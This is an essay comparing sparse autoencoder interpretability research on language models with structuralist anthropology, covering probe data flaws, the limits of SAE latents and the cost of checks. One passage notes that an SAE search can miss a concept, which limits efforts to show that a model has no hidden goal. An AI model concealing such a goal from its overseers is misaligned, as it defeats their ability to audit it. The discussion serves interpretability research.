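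While training probes to recognize harmful requests, Smith and colleagues used an SAE and found that their harmful and harmless examples also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. The team fixed the data, but thought it might have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

When researchers use latents to suggest hypotheses and then test these by other means, it matters less that two SAEs find different latents. But if a search of one SAE's latents doesn't turn up a concept, the model may still have it, because a different SAE might have found it. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to show that a model has no hidden goal.

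Some researchers who used SAEs had never expected more. Tom McGrath argued that unsupervised methods, which work without labels, are the only way to learn something really new, and that the choice of method matters less than that aim. Sam Marks was happy to describe SAEs as "fancy clustering" with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, even vague interpretability should be. He also believed SAEs were useful for more than discovery. Researchers had used their latents to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of people's professions, without any examples that separated gender from profession.

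In 1964, Burling similarly limited what he claimed for componential analysis. He still valued it as a way to find rules for using kin terms as speakers do, but he did not claim to know how speakers think. Those rules had to give the right term for every relative, whereas an SAE used for exploration can miss a lot and still be useful if some of the hypotheses people draw from it are right.

This is also close to Lévi-Strauss's position as Derrida described it, in which an analyst keeps a concept as a tool without believing it is true. Derrida asked whether all such accounts are equally good. Researchers can partly answer that question here by comparing how well the tools perform a task.

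### Faster and cheaper checks

The comparison is possible because AI researchers share much of their material. Anyone can download GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma, and often the SAEs and code from an earlier study. Someone who doubted Lévi-Strauss's account of the Tsimshian had to return to old records or do new fieldwork among people whose lives had changed. Lévi-Strauss published his Asdiwal study in the late 1950s, and Adams and Kasakoff challenged its facts in 1974. Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAE research only 17 months after Bricken and colleagues' paper.

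Repeating the work can be expensive. Gerasimov and colleagues could afford many SAEs for a small model, but Potts estimates that training a collection like Gemma Scope would cost more than $200,000 in computing alone. Testing existing SAEs costs much less. Potts says the AxBench team built its test in a few months on a very small budget.

The critics also included people who had built the tools. A team at Google DeepMind, which had produced Gemma Scope, reported that its own prediction had failed. Foucault and Derrida had distanced themselves from structuralism mostly by arguing about its concepts, while AI researchers could also compare SAEs with simpler methods, such as linear probes and prompting, on the same data.

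Marks objected that the probing comparison tested the wrong thing. Nanda replied that the size of the gap between SAEs and linear probes still counted against SAEs. Detecting harmful requests is a task people care about, and if a linear probe can do it well while an SAE can't, either harmful intent isn't one of the model's own concepts or the SAE has failed to find it.
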